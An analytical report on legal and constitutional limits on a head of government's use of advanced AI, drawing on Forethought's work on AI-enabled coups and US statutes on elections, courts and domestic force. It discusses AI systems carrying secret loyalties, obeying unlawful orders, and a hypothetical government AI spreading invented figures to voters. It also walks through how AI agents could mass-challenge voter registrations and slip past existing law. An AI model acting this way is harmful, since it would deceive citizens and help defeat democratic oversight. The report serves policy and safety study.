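# Legal and constitutional limits on executive control of superhuman AI

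## Why control of advanced AI by a head of government is a legal problem

Legal limits on executive control of AI are rules about what a president, prime minister or other head of government may do with very capable AI systems. The executive is the branch of government that carries out the law and commands the armed forces. Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms top human experts in fields that matter for holding power, such as strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons design. Most constitutions already forbid a leader from cancelling an election or locking up judges, but they rely on people to block such orders, and AI may replace those people. Most examples in this report come from the United States because most leading developers and most published proposals are American.

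*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, starts by observing that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out the decisions, and a broad workforce produces the wealth. Any of them can refuse, stall, leak or resign. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and civilian officials sometimes refuse orders too. In the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The next official in line carried it out, but the refusals had already made the order a public scandal.

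The law supports officials who resist unlawful orders, but these supports do not carry over to AI systems. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, describes what would be lost. Officials who refuse to break the law have protection against punishment at work, and those who break it may face prosecution under a later president. They also have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system has none of this by default, and its builders have strong reasons to optimise it for obedience. It will not leak either, because the government will want it to guard secrets, whereas the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up. It can finish an action before a court has time to forbid it, leaving injured citizens to sue the federal government afterwards, which is harder. On the internet,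 it may act without anyone being able to tell that a government was behind it.

A head of government's control of advanced AI is a legal problem because legislators had little reason to forbid what no leader could do without thousands of willing helpers. Where AI makes those helpers unnecessary, a written rule has to provide the restraint that their ability to refuse once provided, and someone has to be able to enforce it.

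### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues call the danger an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group or one person seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. They identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader and has no independent duty to the law. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default. They expect real pressure, above all in the armed forces and the civil service, for systems that respect the law. But leaders have reasons to ask for obedience and the authority to insist on it, and they face less scrutiny during a war or disaster. The correct instruction is also hard to write. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. Telling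 the robots to put the law first would not resolve every conflict, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is.

Secret loyalty is harder to detect because the system appears to serve the institution that runs it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think executives at an AI developer are the most likely source, though an official or a foreign state might be responsible. In April 2025 they judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system undetected would be very difficult, but they expect it to get easier as AI takes over AI research. A head of government could as easily be the victim of a secret loyalty as its source. The main remedies are audits and buying from more than one supplier.

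The remaining condition is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. Rising costs or a government decision to centralise development could reduce the number of leading developers. Executives or officials within a developer might then keep the best systems to themselves, and a head of state could demand access on grounds of national security. Drafters can use rules on government purchasing to address the two kinds of loyalty, because a disloyal system does its damage once an agency or an army has deployed it. Those rules may not cover a leader who has private use of a developer's best model, since no deployment is needed.

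The argument is based on incentives and hypothetical scenarios, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. They also say that all three conditions presuppose AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

### Powers the presidency already has

In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the national security division of the US Justice Department, describes five ways AI concentrates power in the White House. Each builds on powers that presidents already hold. He claims that none requires superintelligence, or even artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), so this danger arrives sooner.

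Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. Presidents draw these partly from the Constitution and partly from statutes in which Congress granted them in advance. Courts usually defer when a president invokes them, with exceptions such as the Supreme Court's rulings on detention after the attacks of September 2001. Rozenshtein argues that these powers were limited in practice because emergencies ended. AI gives hostile states and groups a cheap and constant means of attack, so the threat may never recede, and the surveillance a president sets up in one crisis stays in place for the next.

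Advanced AI could let a president fully enforce ordinary laws. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than officials can apply, so prosecutors and agencies choose their cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that courts should generally leave those choices alone because enforcement resources are scarce. Rozenshtein asks what happens when those resources are no longer scarce. A president could order a single AI system to find every person who has overstayed a visa and open a case against each. Rozenshtein speculates that the president might even argue that his constitutional duty to take care that the laws be faithfully executed requires this. Whether or not a court accepted that argument, the total punishment would exceed anything Congress intended, because Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials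 would overlook minor breaches.

Information dominance rests on the doctrine that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Until recently, a shortage of staff and time limited how much the government could say, but AI brings the cost of a personalised message close to zero. Rozenshtein finds nothing in the case law that would cap how many such messages a president may send.

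The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box". The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is classification. Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive, and the executive may not understand the AI system's decisions either. Cyber operations can also be over in seconds, before any congressional committee hears of them.

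These four mechanisms widen what a president can do, while the fifth, AI as a proxy for the president's preferences, changes how much control he has over how it is done. The federal government has nearly three million civilian employees, and a president has time for perhaps thirty issues. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would have to run their memos and draft decisions through the model, which would supply a presidential view even on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. Staff would periodically show him a sample of the results and correct the model.

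The proxy is the most original of the five and the least well supported. In the lecture, Rozenshtein cites as a precedent the use of an AI model by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to sort federal employees' replies to mass emails. Less than seven weeks later, speaking to the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that he knew of the work on one set of those emails only from press reports and could not say how far it had gone. Goldsmith doubts that anyone can train a model on preferences as unstable as Donald Trump's. He also asks what would happen to the deliberation between agencies that brings a president facts he did not have, and he is very sceptical that the government has the competence to build a proxy within three to five years. Rozenshtein answers that the model should be compared with human subordinates,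 who also misread their president, and that it would matter most in obscure parts of government that no political appointee is watching. He concedes that the all-embracing version is unlikely in that time, but maintains that making the executive even ten percent more powerful would be a very large change.

The smaller claim is enough to concern a legislature. It also means that a statute limited to superhuman AI would cover the cases that worry Davidson and colleagues but miss all five of Rozenshtein's mechanisms.

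### Coup, self-coup and lawful erosion

Different laws apply to different kinds of coup. In a military coup the armed forces remove the government, as Myanmar's army did in February 2021 when it detained civilian leaders on the day a new parliament was due to sit. The law of mutiny and treason covers this kind of coup, and it relies on soldiers' duty to disobey unlawful orders. A weapon that operates without soldiers lacks this safeguard unless a statute or contract requires its makers to design it to reject such orders.

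A self-coup is an unlawful extension of power by a leader who holds office lawfully. In April 1992, for example, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and purged the courts with the army's support. Mutiny law is of little use in such a case because the person giving the unlawful orders is the lawful commander. Legal protection depends instead on how tightly the constitution limits emergency powers and whether anyone can remove or prosecute the leader.

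Gradual erosion may involve no unlawful act. After Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it adopted a new constitution, changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges and enlarged their court, and it had the votes for each step. A criminal prohibition would cover little of this. Protection has to come from rules that a temporary majority cannot easily change, and from requirements for consent before a new power is used. Most of what Rozenshtein describes is gradual erosion.

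### Government use in late 2026

American agencies already use AI widely, mostly for modest work. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. Sources differ on the previous year's total, which was 1,757 according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and 2,133 according to CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 of the 2025 uses, about half, as having reached a pilot or deployment. The Pentagon has gone further. Its platform GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, had more than two million users in a single week, Graham (2026) reported in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. In the platform's first six months, staff also deployed hundreds of thousands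 of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, according to the Department of War (2026). One agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The head of the US DOGE Service said in November that her own agent had pursued a tax refund for her, uploading a missing document and telephoning the city, but staff at the federal health department still had no agents at work, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. Use may even dip for a while, according to a forecast by the chief scientist of Congress's audit office cited in ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

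This office work is competent clerical labour rather than anything superhuman, but clerical labour is most of what a bureaucracy does. Staff cuts add to the incentive to use AI. A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) mentioned the loss of "really good people" together with the arrival of GenAI.mil. In October, an Agriculture Department official went further, calling it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop because the department no longer has the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring, while a customs official at the same event still favoured human review. The human check can disappear for budget reasons alone, without anyone planning to seize power.

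### The case for closer control

Goldsmith objects mainly on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Presidents since Jefferson have tried to get the civil service to carry out their programmes, and officials who quietly stall those programmes don't answer to voters. If AI applied an elected president's policy quickly and uniformly across offices, citizens would know whom to blame for the result. Rozenshtein concedes much of this. Software that treats identical cases identically might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than officials do, and he expects AI to bring faster service and less bias. Some contributors to the Lawfare agenda want AI to have an expansive role in administration.

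Goldsmith asks why one should speak of dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein replies that this objection depends mostly on the second condition. Law-following AI, meaning AI designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user or owner orders them, is easy to describe, but it is much less obvious how to build it. Congress may also lack the will to require it, or in some respects the power. Beyond that, he says, the dispute depends on one's view of the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power.

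Goldsmith's point should shape how the law is drafted. A law that kept public administration slow for its own sake would deny voters something they are entitled to. But the accountability he has in mind depends on the next election, and on courts and a legislature that can find out what the executive did. If a leader uses an AI system to weaken any of these, there are no longer grounds for trusting that leader with it. The democratic argument therefore supports giving the executive wide freedom to carry out policy, but it does not justify using AI against elections, courts or legislatures.

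### The order of the drafting work

A drafter starts with existing law, to avoid spending political effort on a prohibition that mutiny or election statutes already contain. The drafter then writes the prohibition, for which Forethought has published candidate rules. Forbidding a leader to misuse AI achieves little if the systems obey him anyway, so the next step is to set conditions on the AI that government buys and uses. One candidate is an authorization requirement, which bars the executive from deploying a kind of AI system until the legislature has approved it. Purchasing conditions lose much of their force if the state supplies its own AI, so nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or operating control of an AI developer, its computers or its models, needs separate terms.

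Drafters also have to decide who could enforce the rules against a head of government who directs the prosecutors and who, in the United States, keeps broad immunity for official acts even after leaving office. The answer affects whether the rules need to be a statute, a treaty or a constitutional amendment. Drafters can hardly leave the timing until last, because an American president can veto limits on his own power and has more to lose by signing them once the systems work.

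## Find the gaps in existing law

A leader who used force or fraud against an election, a court or a legislature would commit several federal crimes. Congress wrote nearly all of the relevant statutes with human offenders and helpers in mind, and the newer rules on government AI do little to update them. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, points out that most of the newer rules are executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. A drafter therefore has to check whether each older statute still works if no human subordinate carries out the act.

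Existing law still applies, at least in part, in almost every case where an AI replaces a human subordinate. Under section 2 of the federal criminal code, a person who wilfully causes a criminal act is as guilty as if he had done it himself, and using a machine is no excuse. But the law would lose its deterrent effect on subordinates. A colonel has good reason to refuse a criminal order that the president can give without risking prosecution, because the colonel lacks the president's immunity for official acts and cannot be sure of a pardon. An AI carrying out the same order would not face prosecution.

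A leader with no subordinates is an extreme case, but leaders already need fewer of them. Rozenshtein reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. A leader who needs only one in a hundred of the original staff can choose the people most willing to follow orders.

### Elections

Section 592 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone in the civil or military service of the United States to order, bring or keep "troops or armed men" at a place where a general or special election is under way. The penalty is up to five years in prison and disqualification from federal office. The only exception is for force needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. A nineteenth-century version, reproduced on govinfo, also let troops keep the peace at the polls, but Congress later removed that exception.

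The legal guide *Troops at Polls* explains that the ban on troops or armed men at polling places applies to whoever gives the order, not to the personnel who follow it. The ban also prevents FBI agents from investigating inside a polling place on election day, because they must carry weapons on duty. It therefore depends on armed people being physically present. An armed robot is neither a soldier nor a man, and the ban may not cover it, because courts tend to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The ban also appears not to cover an unarmed drone that films the queue, or an attack on the voter database, which happens away from any polling place. Whether a president counts as a person in the civil or military service, as the offence requires, is also unsettled.

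A president might use a cyberattack as a pretext for sending troops. The Center for American Progress' *Presidents Cannot Distort Laws To Justify Deploying Federal Forces* argues that the exception for armed enemies does not cover an adversary's cyberattacks. The Center is an advocacy organisation, but this is the natural reading of "armed".

The ban is a current issue even for human forces. Days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Lonsdorf and Martínez-Beltrán (2026) reported in *Immigration briefing* that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had denied any plan to send troops to the polls, while President Trump sidestepped the question. The Department of Homeland Security did not rule out an arrest if a public safety threat endangered a polling place. Advocates told the reporters that frightening voters does not require an agent at the door, because hundreds of local police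 agencies already work with federal immigration officers. An AI system could also frighten voters by sending each one a personal warning about immigration checks.

Section 594 would cover a warning of that kind if it amounted to a threat. This part of the U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for anyone who intimidates, threatens or coerces another person to interfere with their vote in a federal election. The offender doesn't need a weapon, uniform or office, so the rule still works well when a machine delivers the threat. However, the prosecutor must prove that the offender's purpose was to interfere with the person's vote.

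Section 593 covers much more conduct. It forbids setting voter qualifications, imposing election rules that differ from the law, and interfering "in any manner" with an election officer's work. But only an officer or member of the armed forces can commit the offence, so it does not apply if a civilian or the president himself runs the AI agents that interfere.

Civilian officials come under section 595, which punishes those who use their official authority to affect a federal election. But it applies only to people "employed in any administrative position", which hardly describes a president, and it requires a link to an activity that federal loans or grants help to finance. The Hatch Act of 1939 contains a similar rule for almost all federal civilian employees and requires no such link, but its definition of an employee expressly excludes the president and vice-president. Employees who break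 the rule face discipline, such as dismissal or a fine, but not prison. When a Senate-confirmed appointee breaks it, investigators send their findings to the president, who decides what to do. An AI agent is not an employee either, so nobody can be disciplined under the Act if the president's own system does the work.

The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, passed after the attempt to overturn the 2020 presidential election, does better. Each state's governor, or another official named in state law beforehand, certifies the electors by a fixed date, on a certificate with a security feature against forgery. A candidate can challenge the certificate before a three-judge court on a fast schedule. In Congress, an objection needs the support of a fifth of each chamber, up from one member of each, and the vice-president has no power to reject votes. The president has no role in the process, and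 an AI system acting for him cannot exercise a power he does not have. The rules mostly work by settling whose acts have legal effect, without punishing anyone. But they apply only to presidential elections and only after voting ends, so they cannot correct a vote already distorted by corrupted voter rolls.

The main protection before that point is the number of offices that run American elections. The constitutional scholar Aziz Huq told Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that a federal takeover would have extraordinarily high transaction costs because the Constitution spreads the work across states and localities. Hungary's and Poland's governments faced no such obstacle. The barrier is more practical than legal, and AI could lower it because thousands of agents can deal with thousands of county offices at once.

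### Legislatures and courts

Section 1505 of Title 18 makes it a crime to obstruct an inquiry by Congress or one of its committees, either corruptly or by threats or force. Section 1503 similarly protects judges, jurors and the administration of justice in federal courts. One person can commit either offence alone, so the wording would still cover a president who had an AI system threaten a judge. To show that someone acted "corruptly", prosecutors must prove an improper purpose.

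The Supreme Court narrowed a heavier offence, section 1512(c), in 2024. Congress added the section after the Enron scandal of 2001, in which accountants shredded documents. One clause punishes people who destroy or alter records, and the next punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. Both carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors used the "otherwise" clause against hundreds of people who entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Fischer v. United States*, the Court held by six votes to three that the clause covers only harm to the availability or integrity of records, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

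If an AI agent altered electoral certificates on a Senate server or planted a forged exhibit in a court's files, the person who sent it could face the 20-year offence. That offence would probably not apply if robots kept members out of the chamber, or if an agent cut the power and cancelled members' flights, because none of these acts tampers with a record. The federal computer-crime statute might cover some of the hacking, but it exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and the executive would claim to have authorised the hacking.

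Seditious conspiracy, section 2384, is the closest thing in the code to a law against coups. It covers plots to overthrow the government by force or to block the execution of federal law by force. Juries convicted leaders of two militant groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of this crime after 6 January. The crime requires "two or more persons", and federal courts already hold that someone who agrees only with an undercover government agent has not conspired, because nobody else meant to commit the crime. By the same reasoning, a leader whose only accomplices were AI systems would not be guilty. In practice he would still need engineers and data-centre staff for some time yet, and there would be a conspiracy if even one of them knew the plan and joined it. The gap opens only as he stops needing those people, or if they don't know what their systems are doing.

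One person can commit the separate offence of rebellion or insurrection under section 2383, but there still has to be a rebellion or insurrection. Modern courts have hardly considered what counts as one, let alone whether a leader acting with a set of machines would qualify.

### Force at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use "any part" of the Army or the other armed services to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The ban may not cover autonomous weapons, even if they seem to be part of the Army, because they are equipment. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a case about military help for federal agents during the siege at Wounded Knee, a federal court in South Dakota read the ban as covering the active use of troops and not the supply of equipment. Section 275 of Title 10, a later law on military help for the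 police, requires the secretary of defense to forbid direct participation in searches and arrests by "a member" of the services, a term that does not describe an autonomous weapon. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not cover civilian agencies, so a homeland security department would need no exception to use its own drones. The Lawfare agenda lists the rules for military AI on American soil among its open questions.

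Military law also imposes a duty to disobey. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but they can be court-martialed for carrying out an order that any ordinary person would know to be criminal. The military code's sedition offense applies only to someone subject to the code who acts "in concert with any other person", and neither the president nor a machine is subject to the code.

The latest rulings concern the National Guard, state forces that a president can take under federal command. Section 12406 of Title 10 allows this during an invasion or rebellion, or when the president is unable "with the regular forces" to execute the laws. On 4 October 2025, Trump relied on the last ground to call up 300 Guard members in Illinois. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a Supreme Court majority refused to let the deployment go ahead, concluding that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. On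 that reading, a president can use this ground only if he has legal authority to enforce the law with regular troops, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually denies him, and is unable to enforce it even with them.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit went further on 23 October 2026. It ruled two to one that Trump had unlawfully taken command of 4,000 California Guard members in June 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). It held that a rebellion must be a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. The dissenting judge objected that the panel should not have ruled because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal, according to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. The troops had left months before the ruling. The law professor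 Somin argues in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026) that the ruling matters because it confirms that courts can review such decisions and owe the president only limited deference. The ruling should also make it harder to call an anonymous cyberattack a rebellion.

Judicial review depends on judges having accurate facts. The Los Angeles Times reports that another panel had allowed a deployment in Portland based partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. These cases also arose because a president wanted to use soldiers from the states, and a president with enough autonomous systems of his own would not need those soldiers.

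According to Just Security, a president still has two ways to deploy troops after *Trump v. Illinois*, though the Supreme Court majority's reasoning makes both harder. He could claim inherent constitutional authority to send regular troops, or he could invoke the Insurrection Act. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds, warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more. The majority left open whether courts can review a president's finding that the conditions for a deployment exist.

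The Insurrection Act is the largest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. A president can use troops when he "considers" that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Congress does not have to approve the deployment, and the act sets no deadline. Section 253 goes further, allowing him to suppress certain kinds of domestic violence and conspiracy using the militia, the armed forces or "any other means". Congress wrote those words in the nineteenth century, but they easily cover autonomous weapons. AI makes this broad permission more dangerous, rather than creating a gap in a prohibition, because soldiers can balk at an order under the act and machines might not.

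The executive's own lawyers also help decide how wide the exceptions are. Cushing and Masnick report in *posse comitatus* that in September 2026 the Justice Department defended military arrests of migrants in large "national defense areas" that the administration had declared around bases near the Mexican border.

### How far Congress can bind a president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure, and Truman returned the mills.

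Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard test of presidential power. It divides cases by what Congress has done:

- Where Congress has authorised the act, the president has his own powers and all those that Congress can delegate. He loses only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- Where Congress has been silent, he must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
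- Where Congress has forbidden the act, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Much government use of AI falls in the zone of twilight, where Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. A prohibition would therefore be useful even if nobody prosecuted a president under it, because it would change what a court asks when someone sues. Conversely, if Congress passes a vague law urging agencies to adopt AI, government lawyers may cite it as authorisation.

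A statutory prohibition would not bind the president in every area. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the executive disregard a passport statute because the power to recognise foreign governments belongs to the president alone. Presidents make similar claims about battlefield command and control of their subordinates. Huq told Gultasli that the court had just accepted, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that a president may remove almost any official below him in the executive branch. Congress may therefore find it easier to forbid an act than to protect the official who is supposed to stop it from being fired. Congress has much stronger authority over elections, because the Constitution lets it and the states set the rules for congressional elections and gives the president no role beyond signing or vetoing bills.

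Youngstown's principle would still apply if AI replaced the president's human subordinates, because a seizure without authority is unlawful whoever carries it out. But the remedy would be weaker. The mill owners in Youngstown sued Sawyer, the secretary who held the mills, and courts are very reluctant to issue orders to a president directly. DiNapoli thinks presidents will inevitably have their own AI model in the Oval Office. He describes an adviser, which would leave the decisions to the president and the action to others. If such a model could also act, there might be no subordinate official to sue.

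### Why official persuasion is almost free of rules

The government speech doctrine exempts the government's own messages from First Amendment limits. The Supreme Court defends it on the grounds that a government has to be able to argue for its policies, and that voters can remove officials whose message they dislike. Voters can only do so if they know who is speaking, but the doctrine does not require the government to identify itself as the source of its messages. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court treated beef advertisements as government speech even though they carried the name of America's beef producers. Justice Souter objected in dissent that nobody can hold a government accountable for a message when it conceals that the message is its own.

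Rozenshtein imagines how this could work in 2027. After a presidential scandal, a White House AI system sends a worried parent in Ohio invented local crime figures, while a law student next door reads about partisan witch hunts. The system also gets social media companies to bury news of congressional hearings, and it drowns out critics with millions of posts. The Constitution clearly limits only the dealings with the companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private firms to suppress speech but may not coerce them. The invented figures break no general law, since the federal false-statements offence mainly covers lies told to the government. No general law caps the number of posts either.

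Spending law fills a little of the gap. Since the 1950s, Congress's spending bills have barred agencies from using the money for unauthorised publicity or propaganda. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, treats covert propaganda as a breach but cannot punish anyone for it. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had committed a breach by running a social media campaign that hid the agency's role. Intelligence law also forbids covert action meant to influence American politics or public opinion, but it defines covert action as activity aimed at conditions abroad. Both rules were already narrow when propaganda was slow and expensive to produce, and replacing staff with AI does not weaken their wording.

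### A worked example: challenges to voter registrations

A president who wants fewer opposition voters in twenty contested House districts could direct AI agents to compare the voter rolls with federal databases, find likely opponents whose records don't match, and challenge their registrations. Local officials would then have to investigate the challenges, perhaps thousands in a single county.

If a military officer runs the agents, section 593 fits well. The prosecutor must prove that the officer belongs to the armed forces and either interfered with election officers' work or tried to prevent qualified voters from voting. Swamping a registrar's office with baseless challenges could count as interference "in any manner". If a civilian official runs the agents, the prosecutor must use section 595 and prove that the official used government authority for the purpose of affecting the election,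 and that the work had the required link to federal loans or grants. The Hatch Act would also apply, but only as grounds for discipline.

If the president runs the agents himself, section 593 and the Hatch Act do not apply, and section 595 probably does not either. Section 594 could apply to him, but the prosecutor would have to prove intimidation, threats or coercion, and a form sent to a registrar is not, on its face, a threat to anyone. Plaintiffs have struggled to prove intimidation even in civil cases. Before Georgia's Senate runoffs of January 2021, the activist group True the Vote announced challenges to hundreds of thousands of registrations. The trial judge found in 2024 that its list "utterly lacked reliability" but that the plaintiffs had not proved voter intimidation under the Voting Rights Act.

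A prosecutor could also use section 242, which makes it a crime for even a single person to wilfully deprive someone of a constitutional right while acting under colour of law. The prosecutor must show that the president meant to take away the right to vote and that voters actually lost it, so challenges that the registrar rejects would not count. Section 241 covers an agreement to violate rights even if it fails, but it requires at least two people. Section 598 forbids using authority under an appropriation act to obstruct someone's vote. Congress wrote it in 1939 with relief payments in mind, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that funding for an AI programme confers such authority. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 punishes people who knowingly submit false registration applications or false ballots, but does not mention false challenges.

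Purpose may be even harder to prove. If the president names the twenty districts, his instruction is strong evidence of it. But if he only says "clean up the rolls", and a system trained on his preferences works out where this would help him most, then perhaps no human had the purpose that sections 594 and 595 require. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that does not establish purpose.

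The rules that bind the states offer more protection. Under the 1993 act, a state must finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election, whoever supplied the names. But after that date it may still remove individual voters based on evidence specific to each. An AI system can assemble a separate file on each of 50,000 voters, which makes a mass purge look like 50,000 individual cases. State law can also require a human challenger. Georgia, for example, accepts challenges only from voters in the same county or municipality. The president would have to recruit local people to sign the forms, and some might refuse or talk to a reporter.

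### The audit by target

| Target | Existing rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling places | Section 592 | Officials who send soldiers or armed people | Armed robots, unarmed surveillance, cyberattacks |
| Election administration | Sections 593 and 595, Hatch Act | Military officers who interfere; civilian officials who misuse their authority | A president who uses AI agents without staff |
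| Voters | Sections 594, 241 and 242 | Threats by anyone; joint plots against voting rights; wilful denial of the vote by officials | Mass challenges that threaten nobody; cases where no person had the purpose |
| The presidential count | Electoral Count Reform Act | False certificates, late rule changes, weak objections | Damage before or during voting; congressional elections |
| Legislatures | Sections 1505, 1512(c) and 2384 | Obstructed inquiries, altered records, violent plots between people | Machines that keep members from meeting; a leader whose only accomplices are AI systems |
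| Courts | Sections 1503 and 1512(c) | Threats to judges and jurors; forged or altered evidence | Hacking that the executive claims to have authorised |
| Force at home | Posse Comitatus Act, sections 275 and 12406 of Title 10 | Troops who enforce the law without authority; unjustified Guard call-ups | Autonomous equipment, civilian agencies, anything the Insurrection Act allows |
| Public opinion | Spending conditions, ban on coercing private firms | Covert propaganda by agencies; threats against platforms | Personalised official messages in any volume |

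## Write the prohibition on using AI against elections, courts and legislatures

Many existing statutes become ineffective when a leader acts through machines instead of people. A new prohibition has to close those gaps while leaving an elected government free to carry out its programme. A drafter in late 2026 can borrow from the proposed rules in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups and from several bills on government AI that members of Congress introduced during the year.

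### Forethought's candidate rules

Davidson and colleagues propose eight rules, which could go into laws, government contracts or model specifications (developers' written statements of how their AI should behave).

| Rule | What it would require | Route to a coup that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| AI follows the law | Developers train AI to refuse to help with law-breaking, including military coups and illegal cyber operations | All routes |
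| Several people control military AI | No individual can command enough military AI to stage a coup; orders pass through several officers or need several senior approvals, possibly with a judicial veto | A flawed command structure |
| AI does not help to insert secret loyalties | AI refuses to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty; developers log and review internal use | Secret loyalties in military AI |
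| Military AI has more than one provider | Several independent AI developers supply the systems used to design and build it | Secret loyalties in military AI |
| Cyber capabilities secure critical systems | Before wide release, defenders use powerful AI to harden AI developers, governments and essential infrastructure, while several people monitor them | Hacking of military AI |
| Government oversees weapons development | Neither private firms nor a small group of officials may pursue powerful AI weapons research without oversight from other government bodies | A rapid, secret build-up of military AI |
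| Developers share strategic and general intellectual capabilities widely | The public gets access or, if that is too risky, many people in the developer, its auditors, the executive and the legislature do | All routes |
| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | Government uses AI only for legitimate state functions, under oversight by several parties, and not to consolidate the power of ruling officials | Gradual erosion and conventional coups |

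Most of these rules govern how developers and armed forces build and organise AI, and only the last restricts the purposes for which an elected leader may use it. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues add a more speculative proposal to strictly prohibit autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Such weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems, but only human soldiers could respond to an insurrection by people. That rule would close the gap that armed robots create in the Posse Comitatus Act, and a court could apply it without determining anyone's intent.

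Davidson and colleagues are unsure which rules would work best, partly because the law is often ambiguous. An AI system could try to infer what the lawmakers meant, but that would give lawmakers power through intentions that nobody else can find in the text. It could defer to a committee, as people defer to courts, but a committee that every AI system obeyed could itself stage a coup. If each system relied on its own reading, someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't choose among these approaches, but they recommend a very large effort to test rules against edge cases, including absurd ones.

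Some acts that help a coup are legal. Inserting a secret loyalty into a model may break no law, so a drafter has to forbid it separately. But rules that are too cautious slow down useful work, which makes them harder to adopt and gives a leader who wants more power a respectable reason to remove them.

### Why partisan use is so hard to define

In a democracy, a government is supposed to win votes by governing well. A president who shortens the queues at veterans' hospitals the month before an election serves both the public and his party. Neither his motive nor the effect settles whether this is partisan, because most politicians want to do both and every popular policy helps the party in power. A ban on consolidating the power of ruling officials has the same problem, since winning re-election consolidates power. The term "legitimate state functions" depends on agreement about what those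 functions are, but parties campaign on what the state should do.

Davidson and colleagues offer a slightly sharper test, under which AI in government should serve the public and the official role of the institution that uses it, and should not bring private or political benefit to individuals or parties. They add that it should not be loyal to particular people or help with personal political campaigns. The rule on campaigns resembles one familiar to American officials from the Hatch Act regulations, which define political activity as activity directed at the success or failure of a party, candidate or partisan group. That definition works for fundraising letters but doesn't help with the hospital queues. Davidson and colleagues also concede that no clear line separates some misuse from legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern of misuse may become visible only over many sessions.

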